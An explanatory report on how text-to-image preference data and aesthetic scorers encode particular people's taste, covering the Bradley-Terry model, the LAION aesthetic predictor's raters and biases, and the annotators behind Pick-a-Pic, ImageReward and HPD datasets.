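# Whose taste is encoded in text-to-image preference data

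## How people's choices between images become a score

Text-to-image preference data record how people judge computer-made images, whether by choosing which of two they prefer, ranking four, or rating one out of ten. Developers of image generators use these records to train scoring models, which give any image a score for quality or appeal. They then use the scores to choose which images a generator learns from and which ones reach its users. The taste reflected in the scores depends partly on who made the judgements and partly on the method used to combine many thousands of separate choices into one scale.

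A text-to-image model, or generator, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or DALL·E 2, produces an image from a written prompt like "a lighthouse in a storm". Most generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise produces a different image, and the prompt seldom specifies the palette, the lighting or how polished the image should look. Training on captioned images teaches a generator what lighthouses look like, but not which of many plausible lighthouse images people would prefer, so developers collect preference labels.

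### What a label records

A preference label is a record that a person chose, ranked or rated one image above another, usually for the same prompt. An annotator is anyone who supplies such a label, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or someone using a product.

The simplest label is a click on one of two images. In the web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built for *Pick-a-Pic*, a user typed a prompt, saw two images, and clicked the better one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rank between four and nine images per prompt. One ranking yields many comparisons, since four images contain six pairs and nine contain 36. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) split rankings of four images into pairs, so one person's ordering entered the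 training data as six choices.

To give a rating, an annotator looks at a single image and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. Developers average the marks and train a model, called an aesthetic predictor, to predict the average. It doesn't use the prompt. A model trained on comparisons is called a reward model, and it normally takes both the prompt and the image as input. The term "scorer" covers both kinds of model.

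A click records which image a person preferred but not how strongly, so a slight preference and a strong one look identical in the data. A rating captures some of that strength, but one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 8.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models for images rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every image a score r. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

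The chance that a person picks image A over image B depends only on the gap between their scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is 1 point higher, and 88% when it is 2 points higher.

Nobody observes the scores, so developers infer them from the choices. They take a backbone, a network already trained on images and text for some other purpose, and adjust it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the standard quantity to minimise, which is the average, over all labels, of −log P(chosen image preferred to rejected image). For a single pair, this penalty is 0.69 if both images get the same score, 0.13 if the chosen image scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

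Kirstain and colleagues built their scoring model on CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. CLIP turns the prompt into one list of numbers and the image into another. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and rescales the sum to get the score. When a person rated two images as tied, the researchers set the training target for that pair at 50–50.

The formula makes the strong assumption that every image has a place on one scale of quality, shared by all annotators. It treats disagreement between annotators as noise, which is more likely when the images are close in quality, and doesn't account for people wanting different things. Standard training also counts each label separately, so a hundred clicks from one enthusiast have as much weight as one click each from a hundred people.

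A rescaled version of the same formula gives the Elo rating in chess, where it is reasonable to treat a weaker player's win as chance. But an annotator who picks the quieter of two pictures may prefer quieter pictures.

### Two groups, one score

Suppose annotators compare a glossy image with a muted one. Group 1 picks the glossy image 90% of the time and group 2 only 20% of the time. If group 1 supplies 60% of the labels, the glossy image wins 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62% of the pooled comparisons. Inverting the formula gives a score gap of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49, in favour of the glossy image. A single population in which everyone leans slightly towards gloss could produce the same gap as these two groups with firm and opposite tastes.

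Now change only who gets asked.

| Group 1's share of the labels | Labels favouring glossy | Score gap, glossy minus muted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | +1.15 |
| 60% | 62% | +0.49 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| about 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 |

Below a share of about 43% the ranking flips, although nobody's taste has changed. Recruitment alone settles which image the scorer puts on top.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information that affects people's choices but that the scorer never receives, such as which group a person belongs to. They proved that when developers pool choices affected by hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons each option would win against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally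 frequent comparison of every pair, and scores that can take any value, so it describes real reward models only approximately.

An image's score can depend as much on which other images developers show people as on which people they ask. Suppose the example also includes a plain snapshot, and group 1 still supplies 60% of the labels. Group 1 picks the glossy image over the snapshot 95% of the time, but group 2, which strongly dislikes gloss, does so only 20% of the time. The groups prefer the muted image to the snapshot 90% and 95% of the time, respectively. The glossy image then wins 62% of its comparisons with the muted one and 65% of those with the snapshot, an average of 63.5%. The muted image wins 38% and 92%, an average of 65%, so it gets the higher score even though the glossy image still wins most of their direct comparisons.

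The score also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer one image over another. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this problem with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This benefits the majority slightly but harms poorer students a great deal. Choices between images rarely have such high stakes, but the score is calculated the same way.

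*Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of language models, reports that reward models gave pairs that split the annotators about as wide a score gap as pairs on which they agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. A gap that wide hides the disagreement that a small gap, like the one for 62% in the table, would show. Image scorers may behave differently, but they commonly train on the same formula.

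The example also helps in interpreting the accuracy figures reported for reward models. On the glossy–muted pair, a scorer that doesn't know each annotator's group can match at most 62% of the choices, while one that does could match 86%. A modest accuracy may therefore reflect random clicking, real differences in taste, or both. Xu and colleagues measured inter-annotator agreement, or how often two of their annotators made the same choice, at 65.3%. Wu and colleagues concede in their dataset's documentation that they mostly cannot tell noise from a difference in aesthetic criteria.

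Kirstain and colleagues describe their scorer, PickScore, as superhuman because it predicted users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. The experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and they did not know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind. The comparison shows that a model can learn to predict a group's choices better than outsiders can, but not that it judges pictures better than people do.

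### What developers do with a score

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audits widely used scorers and describes their use at nearly every stage of an image generator's development and use. Scorers have four main uses.

Taste can first enter when developers filter the training images, before anyone has typed a prompt. In *Lens* (2026), a report on a generator trained on about 800 million images, the developers discarded every candidate image that scored below 3 on the scorer Aesthetic Predictor v2.5. For *WeLM-Image* (2026), Tencent's WeChat Vision group built its own scorer. It gathered pairwise judgements from people or other models, combined them into rankings, and trained the scorer to capture "our internal criteria for visually appealing and trainable images". The group uses the scores when it assembles training mixtures.

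Tuning, or preference optimisation, means adjusting a finished generator so that its images score higher. The usual objective is the average score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original generator. A variant leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from. Some methods, such as Diffusion-DPO, tune directly on the labels without a separate scorer, so a generator tuned without a reward model may still depend on annotators.

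In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users compare images from competing models. Several of the researchers work for the company behind Arena. They used the reward model to tune the generator FLUX.2-dev, which then gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard. They had to add separate checks for prompt-following and known tricks, because tuning on the preference score alone soon made the images worse.

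A system can use the score without changing the generator by making a batch of images for one prompt and delivering the one that scores highest. Xu and colleagues demonstrated this with batches of 64. Kirstain and colleagues found that human raters preferred the image PickScore selected over the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time. But this kind of selection can hide minority preferences. If a batch holds one glossy and one muted lighthouse, and the glossy one scores 0.49 higher, the system delivers the glossy one every time, even though 38% of labels favored the muted one.

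Finally, researchers rank generators by averaging a scorer's numbers for each one over many prompts. Xu and colleagues showed that their scorer ranked six generators in the same order as human judges did, though the judges were the researchers themselves. A developer can raise a generator's rank by making its images better or by bringing them closer to the taste encoded in the scorer, and the average does not show which happened.

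### Four sources of encoded taste

A reward model's score combines how well an image fits the prompt with how appealing it is in general. Su and colleagues suggest separating the two by averaging an image's score over many different prompts. This leaves the part of the score that doesn't depend on the prompt, which is the natural place to look for taste. That part could have four sources.

The scorer most obviously reflects the annotators' taste, and the two-group example concerns only them. But annotators can choose only among the images they see, and the people who wrote the prompts largely determine the subjects and styles of those images. If most prompts ask for fantasy portraits, the scorer is trained on many comparisons of fantasy portraits and few of botanical drawings, regardless of who the annotators are.

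The dataset's designers also influence whose taste it records, because they write the instructions, choose the generators and decide which labels to keep. Wu and colleagues told annotators to rank an attractive, well-formed image above an ugly or distorted one, even if the latter fits the prompt better. An annotator who follows that rule is reporting the designers' priorities along with personal taste. Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training, which is sensible but required someone to decide what counts as careless or low in quality.

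Finally, the backbone's earlier training can also affect the score. The clearest evidence comes from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on identical preference data from two starting points, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and friendship. Since the labels were the same, the annotators could not have caused the difference.

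How far this applies to images is less certain. Su and colleagues compared HPSv3, a recent image reward model, with its untuned backbone. On one standard set of human choices, the backbone predicted the preferred image 56.6% of the time and HPSv3 did so 66.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of HPSv3's accuracy above chance therefore came from training on the labels. The backbone could still bias the scores, because overall accuracy reveals little about particular leanings, and on images unlike any the annotators saw, the reward model probably relies on what the backbone had already learned.

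In practice the sources are hard to separate. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes PickScore as tracking aesthetic appeal far more than fidelity to the prompt, and attributes this to both the open-ended question that annotators answered and the limits of the CLIP backbone, either of which could produce the pattern alone.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers can use records of how a dataset was built to identify the annotators and their instructions, but these records cannot show that a particular group's taste is reflected in the score. Counts of a dataset's contents show what people saw and picked. Rating studies measure how much people's tastes differ, usually without involving a scoring model.

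Controlled tests give a scorer nearly identical images that differ in one respect, such as the apparent sex of the person shown. These tests can isolate a leaning, but researchers must also test the data and the backbone to find its origin. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, tracing leanings from the recorded choices to the scorers and including CLIP in the comparison.

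In training experiments, researchers change the score or the labels and measure how the generated images change. These experiments, mostly done on open models, give the best evidence of cause. Observing commercial products shows what the public sees, but companies rarely disclose enough to connect a visual style to a set of annotators. Trials that use a wider panel of judges, separate scores for separate groups, or a score fitted to one person test most directly whether different judges would have led to different images.

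## The LAION aesthetic predictor: who rated the images and what it prefers

Christoph Schuhmann, a German high-school teacher, founded the non-profit LAION in 2021 to build open datasets and models. Its dataset LAION-5B lists 5.86 billion images from the web with their captions, including many product shots and presentation slides. In August 2022 Schuhmann announced the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, meant to find the good-looking images in the dataset. Its scores nominally run from 1 to 10.

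*LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) used the predictor to select subsets of the roughly 2.4 billion images with English captions. About 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and 625,000 at least 6.5. Raising the cutoff from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the remaining images, so a preference that shifts scores by a fraction of a point can affect which images a generator learns from. The team behind Stable Diffusion trained its first version on the images scoring 5 or more. *Models All The Way Down* (Buschek and Thorp) reports that Midjourney fine-tuned its generator on the same subset.

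Caldas Vianna argued early on, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, that the ratings behind such filters came from "a very select group of people". In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) investigated who those people were and which images the predictor favours. They identified the raters through trace ethnography, which reconstructs what people did from the documents they left behind, in this case a blog post, code and data repositories, an academic paper and a ten-minute video. To find the predictor's preferences, they examined its scores for LAION's own images and for two large art collections.

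### The people behind the ratings

Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of rated images.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Source of images | Photography contest site | Image generators | LAION-5B |
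| Raters | Members of the contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 LAION volunteers |

AVA is the oldest and largest of the three. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected its photographs and votes from DPChallenge, a site where members enter themed contests and score one another's entries. They describe the voters as amateur and professional photographers but give no nationalities or ages. Taylor and colleagues infer that most voters were Western, because the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time.

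Buschek and Thorp found more direct evidence on the site's public leaderboard of reviewers. The 50 most active had together submitted over 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. These heavy reviewers may differ from the people who voted on the photographs in AVA.

The Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset came from a Discord bot. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, shared the bot in AI-art communities, where volunteers used it to generate and rate images. Writing as JD-P in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, he says the data should help train models to steer generated images towards human preferences. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, reports over 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings, so many images were never rated.

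The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of those ratings. Taylor and colleagues quote Pressman's documentation, in which he describes the participants as largely Western, educated and rich, and warns that their feedback will "lean STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". He also admits that he never surveyed them and only assumed that most lived in the United States and Europe.

LAION-Logos was meant to help the predictor judge images containing text. Taylor and colleagues found it only after searching LAION's Discord server, where Schuhmann had posted an unlisted video giving its location. The dataset has almost no documentation, and its size is uncertain because Schuhmann's announcement mentions 15,000 logos rather than 26,730.

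AVA supplied about 54 million ratings, more than 99% of the total. But the predictor was trained on one average per image, so a Simulacra image with one rating counted as much as a photograph with 210. If the 50 most active Simulacra volunteers spread their ratings evenly over the images, they determined about 30% of the training targets. Together with the 18 logo raters, these 68 people would have determined more than a third of the targets.

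### Choices Schuhmann made by eye

In the video, Schuhmann says that "from [his] subjective taste" including every dataset in the training data once worked best. Taylor and colleagues describe this as weighting the datasets equally, but his words more naturally mean that he repeated none of them, in which case AVA still supplied 60% of the examples.

He chose the model's form in a similar way. After trying several networks, he kept a linear one because he liked the images it ranked highest, although some others had slightly lower prediction error. The code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* has five layers, but the non-linear steps between them are switched off. Five linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the whole predictor reduces to

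score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈

where the e's are the 768 numbers that CLIP assigns to the image, and b and the w's are constants learned from the ratings. Each of CLIP's numbers raises or lowers the score at a fixed rate, whatever the others are. The predictor cannot learn that soft focus suits a portrait but spoils a street scene unless CLIP's numbers already reflect that combination.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that Schuhmann designed the predictor to his own taste. That seems too strong, because he was choosing among models that had learned from other people's ratings, and their errors differed only slightly. His taste could still have mattered a lot if the rejected models ranked images very differently, but the study did not compare them.

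A more serious problem is that the ratings measure different things. Schuhmann's announcement describes them as ratings of how much people liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. That description fits Simulacra and LAION-Logos, but DPChallenge members judged entries to contests with set themes, such as "Skyscape". Their votes partly reflect how well a photograph matches the theme, and votes from different contests are not strictly comparable.

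Murray and colleagues found that contests on gloomy or listless themes got some of the lowest average votes: 4.79 for "Despair", 4.80 for "Fear" and 4.82 for "Pain", on a scale whose midpoint is 5.5. Two of the five highest-scoring contests were open only to previous winners. The predictor was trained on the photographs and their average scores without the themes, so it may have learned to give sad pictures lower scores. Taylor and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

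Averaging also discarded the spread of votes, which AVA had kept for every photograph. Murray and colleagues found that the AVA photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional in subject or technique. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, close to the midpoint, but its votes varied widely. The comments suggest that many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. In the predictor's training data, it looks the same as a photograph that everyone thought was ordinary.

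### Words in the captions

To see what a high score selects for, Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of LAION images scoring 6.5 or more with those of all images scoring at least 4.5. They used pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures whether a word turns up in a subset more often than chance would predict. For a word w and a subset S,

PMI(w, S) = log( P(w and S) / (P(w) × P(S)) )

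P(w) is the share of all captions that contain the word, P(S) is the share of all images that are in the subset, and P(w and S) is the share that meet both conditions. If the word has no connection with the subset, the PMI is zero. Suppose "lighthouse" appears in 1% of all captions and 2% of those in the subset. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 2, so the PMI is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the word were half as common in the subset as overall, the PMI would be about −0.69.

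Among the words for identity groups, "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely than average to be in the high-scoring subset. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were more common there than expected by chance, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were less common. Words for Asian and African people had higher PMI than words for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

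Some of these results are based on very few images. The subset has 15,706 captions that mention women (about 2.5% of the subset), but only 102 with "gay", 20 with "lesbian" and nine with "transgender".

Captions are also an unreliable guide to who is in an image. Taylor and colleagues point out that people often leave whiteness unstated, so a low score for "Caucasian" is weak evidence about images of white people. The search for "white" presumably also picked up many white walls and dresses. Buschek and Thorp add that website owners often write these captions for search engines, with sales in mind.

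PMI also cannot show why the images scored well. If pictures captioned "woman" more often come from professional portrait or fashion shoots, the predictor could be responding to the lighting. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) criticises earlier audits for not controlling for such differences in composition. It tests this predictor and three other scorers by altering individual images.

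The websites hosting the images match the raters' known interests more closely. The 25 most common sites host about 36% of the images scoring 4.5 or more, and many of these sites are shops, stock libraries and web hosts. For images scoring 6.5 or more, the top 25 sites host about 52%, and the sites new to the list are mainly places where artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble, SmugMug and 500px.

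### Images from the Metropolitan Museum

Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more. The table gives results for ten of the 19 departments; the percentages are shares of each department's images.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scoring 6 or more | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
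| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21.1%) | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
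| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

The first five departments in the table hold 45% of the images but 97% of those scoring 6 or more. Taylor and colleagues read this as a bias towards Western art. They acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the difference, and their figures suggest that it explains a lot of it.

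European sculpture and decorative arts are Western, but they are mostly objects, and their median score is almost the same as that of the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania. None of that department's 6,191 images scored 6 or more, but this is unsurprising, because the rate among the European objects would predict only about two. Greek and Roman art, the classical model for much later Western art, has the lowest median of all 19 departments.

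The scores may reflect a cultural bias as well as the difference between pictures and objects. Islamic art scores somewhat below European objects, even though the museum's Islamic collection includes painted manuscript pages. A fairer test would compare flat pictures of similar subjects from different cultures, which is not possible with department averages.

The museum's history also affects the comparison, because it may have collected paintings from one part of the world and mainly carvings or vessels from another. Taylor and colleagues note that its single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is a remnant of the colonial category of "primitive art", which carries over into their analysis.

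The 177 highest-scoring images include 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. Most are realistic landscapes or portraits. The 19th-century printmakers Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige account for 55 of the images. The next most represented artist, the American landscape painter William Trost Richards, has six.

### Paintings by genre and style

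Taylor and colleagues scored 81,444 images from WikiArt, a user-edited online art encyclopedia that provides a comparison with fewer photographed objects. Most of the images are by Western artists working between the mid-1800s and mid-1900s.

| Group | Images | Median score | Scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 (11.7%) |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 (4.9%) |
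| Landscapes | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 (3.8%) |
| Nude paintings | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 (0.2%) |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 (4.9%) |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 (5.9%) |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 (0.5%) |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 |
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 7.09 | 208 (97%) |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 6.94 | 168 (99%) |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 5.51 | 1 (0.1%) |
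| Andy Warhol | 107 | 5.22 | 0 |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 5.17 | 0 |

These results are much better evidence of a leaning than those for the museum departments, because nearly all the works are pictures and most come from the same broad tradition. None of the almost 5,000 abstract paintings scored 6 or more. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or more.

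Two artists, Cortès and Blanchard, account for much of the figure for cityscapes, however. Both painted city scenes, and nearly all their works in the collection scored above 6.5. If all their works are classed as cityscapes, excluding them lowers the genre's share of high scores from 11.7% to 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. The predictor seems to strongly favor something in their paintings rather than cities in general.

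Taylor and colleagues also looked at a random sample of 97 images from the three collections. All 27 images that scored 6.5 or more showed landscapes or nature, cities, or people. Half of the 40 that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects.

### Whether the raters explain the preferences

The predictor's scores seem to fit the raters' backgrounds well. Photographers supplied most of the training images, and the predictor scores realistic scenes highly. Taylor and colleagues say the large share of photographs may explain these high scores. They acknowledge that an audit alone cannot show how a bias arose, so they combined it with the ethnography.

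But the match is weaker for Japanese prints, which make up a third of the museum's highest-scoring images even though none of the records mentions any Japanese raters. Western hobbyists may like Hokusai, as many people do. The predictor may instead favor landscapes in general, or CLIP may already place these prints close to other images that people rate highly. The Simulacra volunteers' supposed taste for fantasy and the esoteric is also hard to detect in the art results, although neither collection has much modern fantasy art that could reveal it.

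Offerman's (2023) master's thesis, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, provides a small check on whether the scores match the taste of people outside these groups. Crowdworkers rated 20 images of buildings using the question in Schuhmann's announcement. The predictor's scores explained about 24% of the variation in the images' average ratings, so there was some agreement, but differences in taste could account for much of the rest.

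People's average ratings were also more extreme than the predictor's scores, which all fell between about 4.4 and 6.1. A model trained to minimise squared error tends to predict scores near the average when ratings are noisy, and most Simulacra and logo images had only one rating each. Offerman found no significant difference between raters from different regions, but the groups were small and uneven, and attractive buildings may appeal to almost everyone.

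Researchers could get much stronger evidence about where the leanings come from by fitting the same linear model to AVA alone and to Simulacra alone, then scoring the museum and WikiArt images again. If realistic landscapes lost their advantage in the Simulacra-only model, the likely source would be AVA's contest photographs and the people who voted on them. If the landscapes kept their advantage in both models, CLIP or a widely shared taste would be a better explanation.

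LAION has already published close to half of this experiment. Schuhmann trained the predictor's first version on only 5,000 Simulacra ratings, before adding AVA, so comparing its scores with the second version's would take little effort. The comparison would not isolate AVA's effect, because the second version also had many more Simulacra ratings.

### Gaze or photorealism

Taylor and colleagues interpret their results using three ideas from art history and film studies, the "imperial gaze" (judging art by white Western tastes), the "realist gaze" (valuing art for imitating the visible world), and the "male gaze" (treating women as something for heterosexual men to look at). They argue that a filter with these biases could exclude non-Western and modern art from training data while including more images of women and more work by independent artists, without the consent of the women or the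 artists.

The realist part has the most support. The imperial part depends heavily on the museum comparison, which doesn't separate the effect of culture from the difference between pictures and objects. Taylor and colleagues fit the Japanese prints into the imperial part by pointing to the West's long fascination with "eastern" art. That may be historically right, but it makes the imperial part difficult to test, since low scores for Japanese art would also have counted as support.

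The claim of a male gaze rests on the caption results, and the WikiArt figures fit it poorly. The female nude is the standard example of the male gaze in Western painting, yet only three of 1,923 nude paintings scored 6.5 or more. Many of those nudes may be in modernist styles, which the predictor scores lower anyway. Murray and colleagues report that four of the five AVA contests with the most votes per image involved nudity or lingerie, but images can attract many votes without being rated highly.

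Taylor and colleagues also say the predictor is better understood as a measure of photorealism. They see no harm in measuring photorealism, but they object to developers treating the result as a measure of how good an image is.

The results seem to fit a preference for attractive pictures of recognisable places and people better than a preference for photorealism. Woodblock prints have outlines and flat areas of colour, and Impressionist paintings score as well as Realist ones. The museum's actual photographs score below its European paintings, perhaps because many are old and faded. Dalí, who painted impossible scenes with great precision, has a lower median score than Picasso. One would expect a camera club to prefer attractive pictures of recognisable subjects, but many people outside camera clubs do too.

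### Where developers still use it

Schuhmann invited others to improve on the predictor, and in his video he asked for volunteers to recreate data-preparation code that he could no longer find. Taylor and colleagues report that LAION had still not released a newer aesthetic model by January 2026.

Developers still use the original LAION predictor. *BlendFusion* (2026), a method for producing synthetic training images, includes an optional filter that discards renders with low LAION aesthetic scores. IQA-PyTorch, a toolbox of image-quality measures, includes the original model trained on all three datasets. The `wibench.metrics.aesthetic.aesthetic` module in ISPRAS's testing toolkit provides a metric based on Schuhmann's code. Researchers who use these tools to compare generators may reward the same kind of realistic scenes that the predictor once selected for training.

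The predictor's use in commercial generators is harder to establish. Stability AI disclosed that early versions of Stable Diffusion relied on LAION data, but for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentions only synthetic and filtered public data.

Aesthetic filtering remains common, often with scorers other than LAION's. *MONET* (2026), an open training dataset, drops images from LAION and another web collection if their aesthetic score is below 5. This filter and a minimum resolution leave about 91 million of some 2.8 billion images. *Fine-T2I* (2026) keeps generated images only if they score above 5.5 on Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, the scorer used for *Lens*. Despite its similar name, this scorer is not a LAION model.

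Some developers have replaced small aesthetic predictors. The *WeLM-Image* team built its own scorer, while *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that reads images and text, to give each image separate scores for aesthetics, technical quality, richness and prompt-following. The developers first discard images with faulty text or poor prompt-following, then apply an aesthetic cut-off of about 74 out of 100. The filter's taste comes from whatever shaped Qwen3-VL's judgements, which is much harder to trace than the votes on a photography site.

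## Who supplied the choices behind the main reward models

The LAION predictor learned mainly from ratings by members of a photography site and a few hundred AI enthusiasts. The best-known reward models learned instead from choices made by people already using image generators online and by workers paid to compare images. Six datasets contain most of these choices. Their makers mostly published more about the annotators than LAION did about its raters, but none of the six papers gives the annotators' nationalities.

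### Choices taken from Discord

The choices in HPD v1, the first Human Preference Dataset, came from users of Stable Foundation, Stability AI's server on the chat platform Discord. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, downloaded the chat history of one channel there instead of recruiting people. Users sent a prompt to a bot, which usually replied with four images, and could then send one image back to get refined versions of it. The researchers extracted these exchanges automatically and recorded the returned image as preferred to the others.

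The dataset contains 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, an average of nine to ten each. The most active user made 267 choices, about 1% of the total, so no single person dominates. The paper doesn't report the combined share of the 50 most active users, the measure that showed the concentration in Simulacra. But the dataset includes anonymised user IDs, so anyone could calculate it.

HPD v1 does not include users' age or sex. Wu and colleagues warn that it represents the taste of a small portion of the world's people and may be biased towards those active in that channel. They add that experienced Stable Diffusion users wrote many of the prompts.

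Users may also send an image back for refinement without liking it best. They might, for example, choose a flawed image with a promising composition. Other people who tried to predict a user's choice were right only 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for random guessing and 43.5% for the scorer trained on the dataset.

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of source for part of their dataset, HPDv3. They collected 331,955 images that users had made with the commercial generator Midjourney on Discord, along with the users' choices among sets of four. They trained their scorer on 150,000 pairs from this collection. One choice from a set of four yields at most three pairs, so these pairs came from at least 50,000 choices. The paper doesn't report how many people made those choices, and it could have been a few hundred heavy users or tens of thousands of occasional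 ones.

Users of the Stable Foundation server influenced the paid datasets too. They wrote the prompts in DiffusionDB, a public collection that supplied all of ImageReward's prompts and about three-quarters of those in HPD v2's training set.

### Volunteers on a web app

Kirstain and colleagues advertised the Pick-a-Pic app on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Users logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and agreed to have their prompts and choices published under anonymised IDs. By the time of the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices. PickScore was trained on an earlier, filtered version of the dataset, with 583,747 choices by 4,375 users.

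The researchers banned people who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable images, ran several copies of the app at once, or judged images implausibly fast. They don't report how many people they banned, or the users' ages, sexes, occupations or nationalities. They acknowledge that the users' preferences may include biases.

Kirstain and colleagues argue that such volunteers judge better than paid workers because they care about the result and know what they had in mind when they wrote the prompt. That is a good reason to trust each choice as a record of what one person wanted, but people who followed a link to an image generator in early 2023 were probably not typical of the public. Some of them may also have been among the Discord users in HPD v1, but the anonymised IDs make this hard to check.

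The average user in the training set made 133 choices. The app stopped people at 1,000 interactions, though the researchers raised that limit from time to time. Even under the original limit, fewer than 600 users could have supplied almost all the training data. The choices were probably spread much more evenly than that, but the paper doesn't report the distribution.

In their paper on HPD v2, Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic came from prompts that appeared more than 50 times, though these were only 4.7% of the distinct prompts. One enthusiast could easily produce that many examples by clicking through many images for the same prompt.

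Kirstain and colleagues largely corrected for these runs of clicks on the same prompt when they trained PickScore. They weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with the same prompt, so a prompt with 100 clicks counts about as much as a prompt with one. A user's influence therefore depends mostly on how many different prompts they judged, and someone who tried 200 prompts still counts about 200 times as much as someone who tried one.

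The test set contains 500 prompts, each written by a different user, with one comparison per prompt. PickScore's reported accuracy therefore gives heavy and light users equal weight, although its training did not. Without information about the users, nobody can tell whether the model's errors mostly affect one kind of person.

### Paid annotators

Xu and colleagues hired the annotators for ImageReward through a professional data-annotation company and say they paid "legal market prices". They report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, a share that no country's adult population comes close to. They give no other demographic facts, such as age, sex or nationality, and don't say how many annotators there were.

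The annotators presumably read Chinese, since according to the instructions they saw machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. The instructions also include a frequently asked question about prompts full of unfamiliar words from Western culture and the names of artists' styles. This evidence doesn't establish the annotators' nationality or where they lived.

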